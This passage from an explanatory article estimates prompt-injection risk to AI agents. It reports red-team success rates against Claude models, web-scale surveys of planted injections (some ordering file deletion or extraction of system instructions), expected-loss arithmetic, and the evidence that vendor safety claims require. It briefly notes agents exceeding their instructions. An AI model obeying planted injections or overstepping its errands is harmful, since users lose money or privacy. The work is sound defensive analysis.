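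Even a test with 3,000 different scenarios can set an upper limit on the failure rate only for attacks like those it includes. Running more trials with the same attacker would not show how often a stronger one succeeds. Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking resisted every attack in an early version of Anthropic's computer-use test. Anthropic then worked with Gray Swan on a stronger attacker. Against the same model, without safeguards, the new attacker succeeded 28.0% of the time with one attempt and in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts.

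The stronger test may overstate the danger to ordinary users. Anthropic says that its scenarios were simplified, that the agent could always find the planted text, and that real attacks would probably succeed less often. Some tests understate the danger. In the coding test for Opus 5, the attacker had practised on earlier models, so the newer models faced attacks designed to beat their predecessors. Reports that give a statistical limit should therefore always describe the attacker.

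### How often people encounter attacks

A failure rate measures how often an agent fails when it meets an attack. Estimating a user's risk also requires knowing how often the agent meets attacks, which is its exposure. The best public evidence on exposure comes from the open web and suggests that dangerous injections there are still rare.

In April 2026, Google published a search for injection phrases in Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots that each cover two to three billion pages, mostly in English. Google used its Gemini model to assess the purpose of each match and whether the text seemed out of place on the page, and people reviewed the results.

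Many of the injections would do an ordinary user little harm. Some website owners asked AI systems to add useful context to a summary. Others wanted to keep AI agents away, including one who tried to lure them to a page that never finished loading. The attempts to promote businesses could lead a shopping agent to make a worse purchase. A few pages contained commands to delete all the files on the user's computer, but Google thought these were unlikely to work.

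Google measured the 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026 by repeating the search on several snapshots. If that growth continued, the number would triple in a year, but three months is a short period. Google also published only the percentage. The number of injections could still be tiny after a 32% rise, so the figure can't be used to estimate a user's exposure.

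Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, provide the missing count for an earlier snapshot. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from October 2025 for 3,963 phrases, then checked the matches by grouping similar ones and inspecting them by hand. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. That is about one-twelfth of the rate of one in 10,000 used earlier to illustrate false alarms. At the measured rate, an agent that read 50 random pages a day would meet an injected page about once every seven years.

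Very few of those injections were attempts at theft. After adding results from two other search services, Khodayari and colleagues had 15,387 injections, of which 13 were written to obtain private information. Nine of the 13 were aimed only at the AI system's own instructions. More than half of the full collection was meant to make a system produce junk, and many were meant to stop companies from copying a site's content. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, so an agent working from screenshots wouldn't see them.

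The researchers also tested whether 13 models would obey these real injections. They showed each model 100 injections, each in four page formats, and asked it to summarize the page. Two closed-source models followed the injections in five of their 800 runs, or 0.6%. Small open models followed them in 8% of runs when they received plain text, which removes clues that the instruction was hidden. These rates are for summaries, not for agents that can click and pay. Because the same 100 injections appear in every format, the 800 runs provide much less evidence than 800 independent trials would.

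Both studies probably undercount attacks, because they can find only phrases the researchers thought to look for. Khodayari and colleagues also point out that a hostile site can show an injection to AI agents and a clean page to the archive's crawler. The rate agents encounter may differ from the overall rate, because agents don't visit pages at random. Injections were less common on the most popular sites, but even among fairly popular sites, shopping and job sites had relatively high rates, and shopping is one of the main things people want agents to do.

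The largest gap is private email, which neither study covers. Exposure there depends on whether someone targets the user. Email providers could measure how many injections reach ordinary inboxes, and publishing that figure would help users more than another scan of the public web.

### From a failure rate to a user's risk

The expected loss over a year is:

exposure × success rate × severity

Exposure is the number of attacks the agent meets, and severity is the cost of each success. Suppose an agent meets ten different attacks in a year and each has a 1% chance of working. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. If a success means paying a fake electricity bill of $389, the expected loss is 10 × 1% × $389, or about $39 a year. These examples are only illustrative, but they show how the three factors trade off:

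| Situation | Attacks met per year | Success rate | Chance of at least one success | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can pay household bills | 10 | 1% | 9.6% | $389 | $39 |
| Same agent with better protections | 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | $389 | $4 |
| Better-protected agent can also move savings | 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | $20,000 | $200 |

In this example, making the protections ten times better saves the user $35 a year, but giving the agent access to the user's savings adds far more than that to the expected loss. Severity is often the easiest factor for users to reduce, because they control what the agent can reach.

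The expected loss can also be misleading. In the last row it is $200, but about 99% of users lose nothing and the rest lose $20,000, which many households couldn't absorb. Some harms, such as a stranger reading a medical letter, have no obvious price. For these, the chance of at least one success is more useful than an average in dollars.

The 9.6% figure assumes that the ten attacks are independent. If the user receives ten copies of one email, and the agent always responds to it in the same way, the chance of any success is still 1%, but if one copy works, all ten do.

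Every errand gives an agent a chance to overreach. An agent that exceeded its instructions in only 0.5% of errands would have a 92% chance of doing so at least once in 500 errands. Most of those mistakes might be trivial, but someone who uses an agent every day should expect some. A vendor that reports only resistance to injection therefore omits a risk that its customers may face much more often.

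### What evidence a vendor's claim would need

A claim should identify the whole system that the vendor tested. Anthropic's September 2026 injection tests of Claude Fable 5.1 included a feature that can pass a blocked request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. This is a sensible way to test what customers get, but the result applies only to the two models and the classifier together, and would no longer apply if Anthropic changed the older model.

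Claims of improvement can need even more trials than claims about a single product. Testers would need about 4,700 independent trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Small differences in smaller tests are often due to chance. When Anthropic added probes to Opus 5 without extended thinking in computer use, the success rate rose from 0.39% to 0.43%. Anthropic said this was one extra success in 2,800 attempts, which was indistinguishable from chance.

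The trial numbers in this table are minimums for independent scenarios that resemble what customers do:

| Claim | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| "Stops 99% of attacks" | At least 300 scenarios with no failures, or about 475 with one. The vendor should state how many attempts each attacker had and how much harmless content or activity the product blocked. |
| "No attack succeeded in our tests" | The number of different scenarios, with repeated runs listed separately, and a description of the attacker. With 129 scenarios, this supports "below 2.3%". |
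| "Fewer than one attack in 1,000 succeeds" | At least 3,000 scenarios with no failures, using new attacks adapted to the current version. |
| "Withstands determined attackers" | Success per scenario after 1, 10, 50 and 200 attempts, with separate results for the weakest scenarios. |
| "Twice as safe as the last version" | The same scenarios, attempts and settings for both versions. If the old failure rate was 1%, about 4,700 trials of each. |
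| "Always asks before spending money" | Thousands of purchases, including ones where the user's permission is ambiguous. "Always" is more than any number of trials can prove, so the vendor should give an upper limit. |
| "You stay in control" | The share of harmful requests that real users refuse after weeks of mostly harmless ones. |
| "Does only what you ask" | At least 300 tempting tasks without an attacker for "below 1%", plus tasks in which the user does authorise the extra step. |
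| "The agent can't see your password" | An inspection of the software that keeps the password from the model, followed by attempts to get around it. A failure rate is the wrong measure for a fixed rule. |
| "The risk to you is low" | The failure rate, a measurement of how often customers' inboxes and web pages contain attacks, and the largest loss that the agent's permissions allow. |
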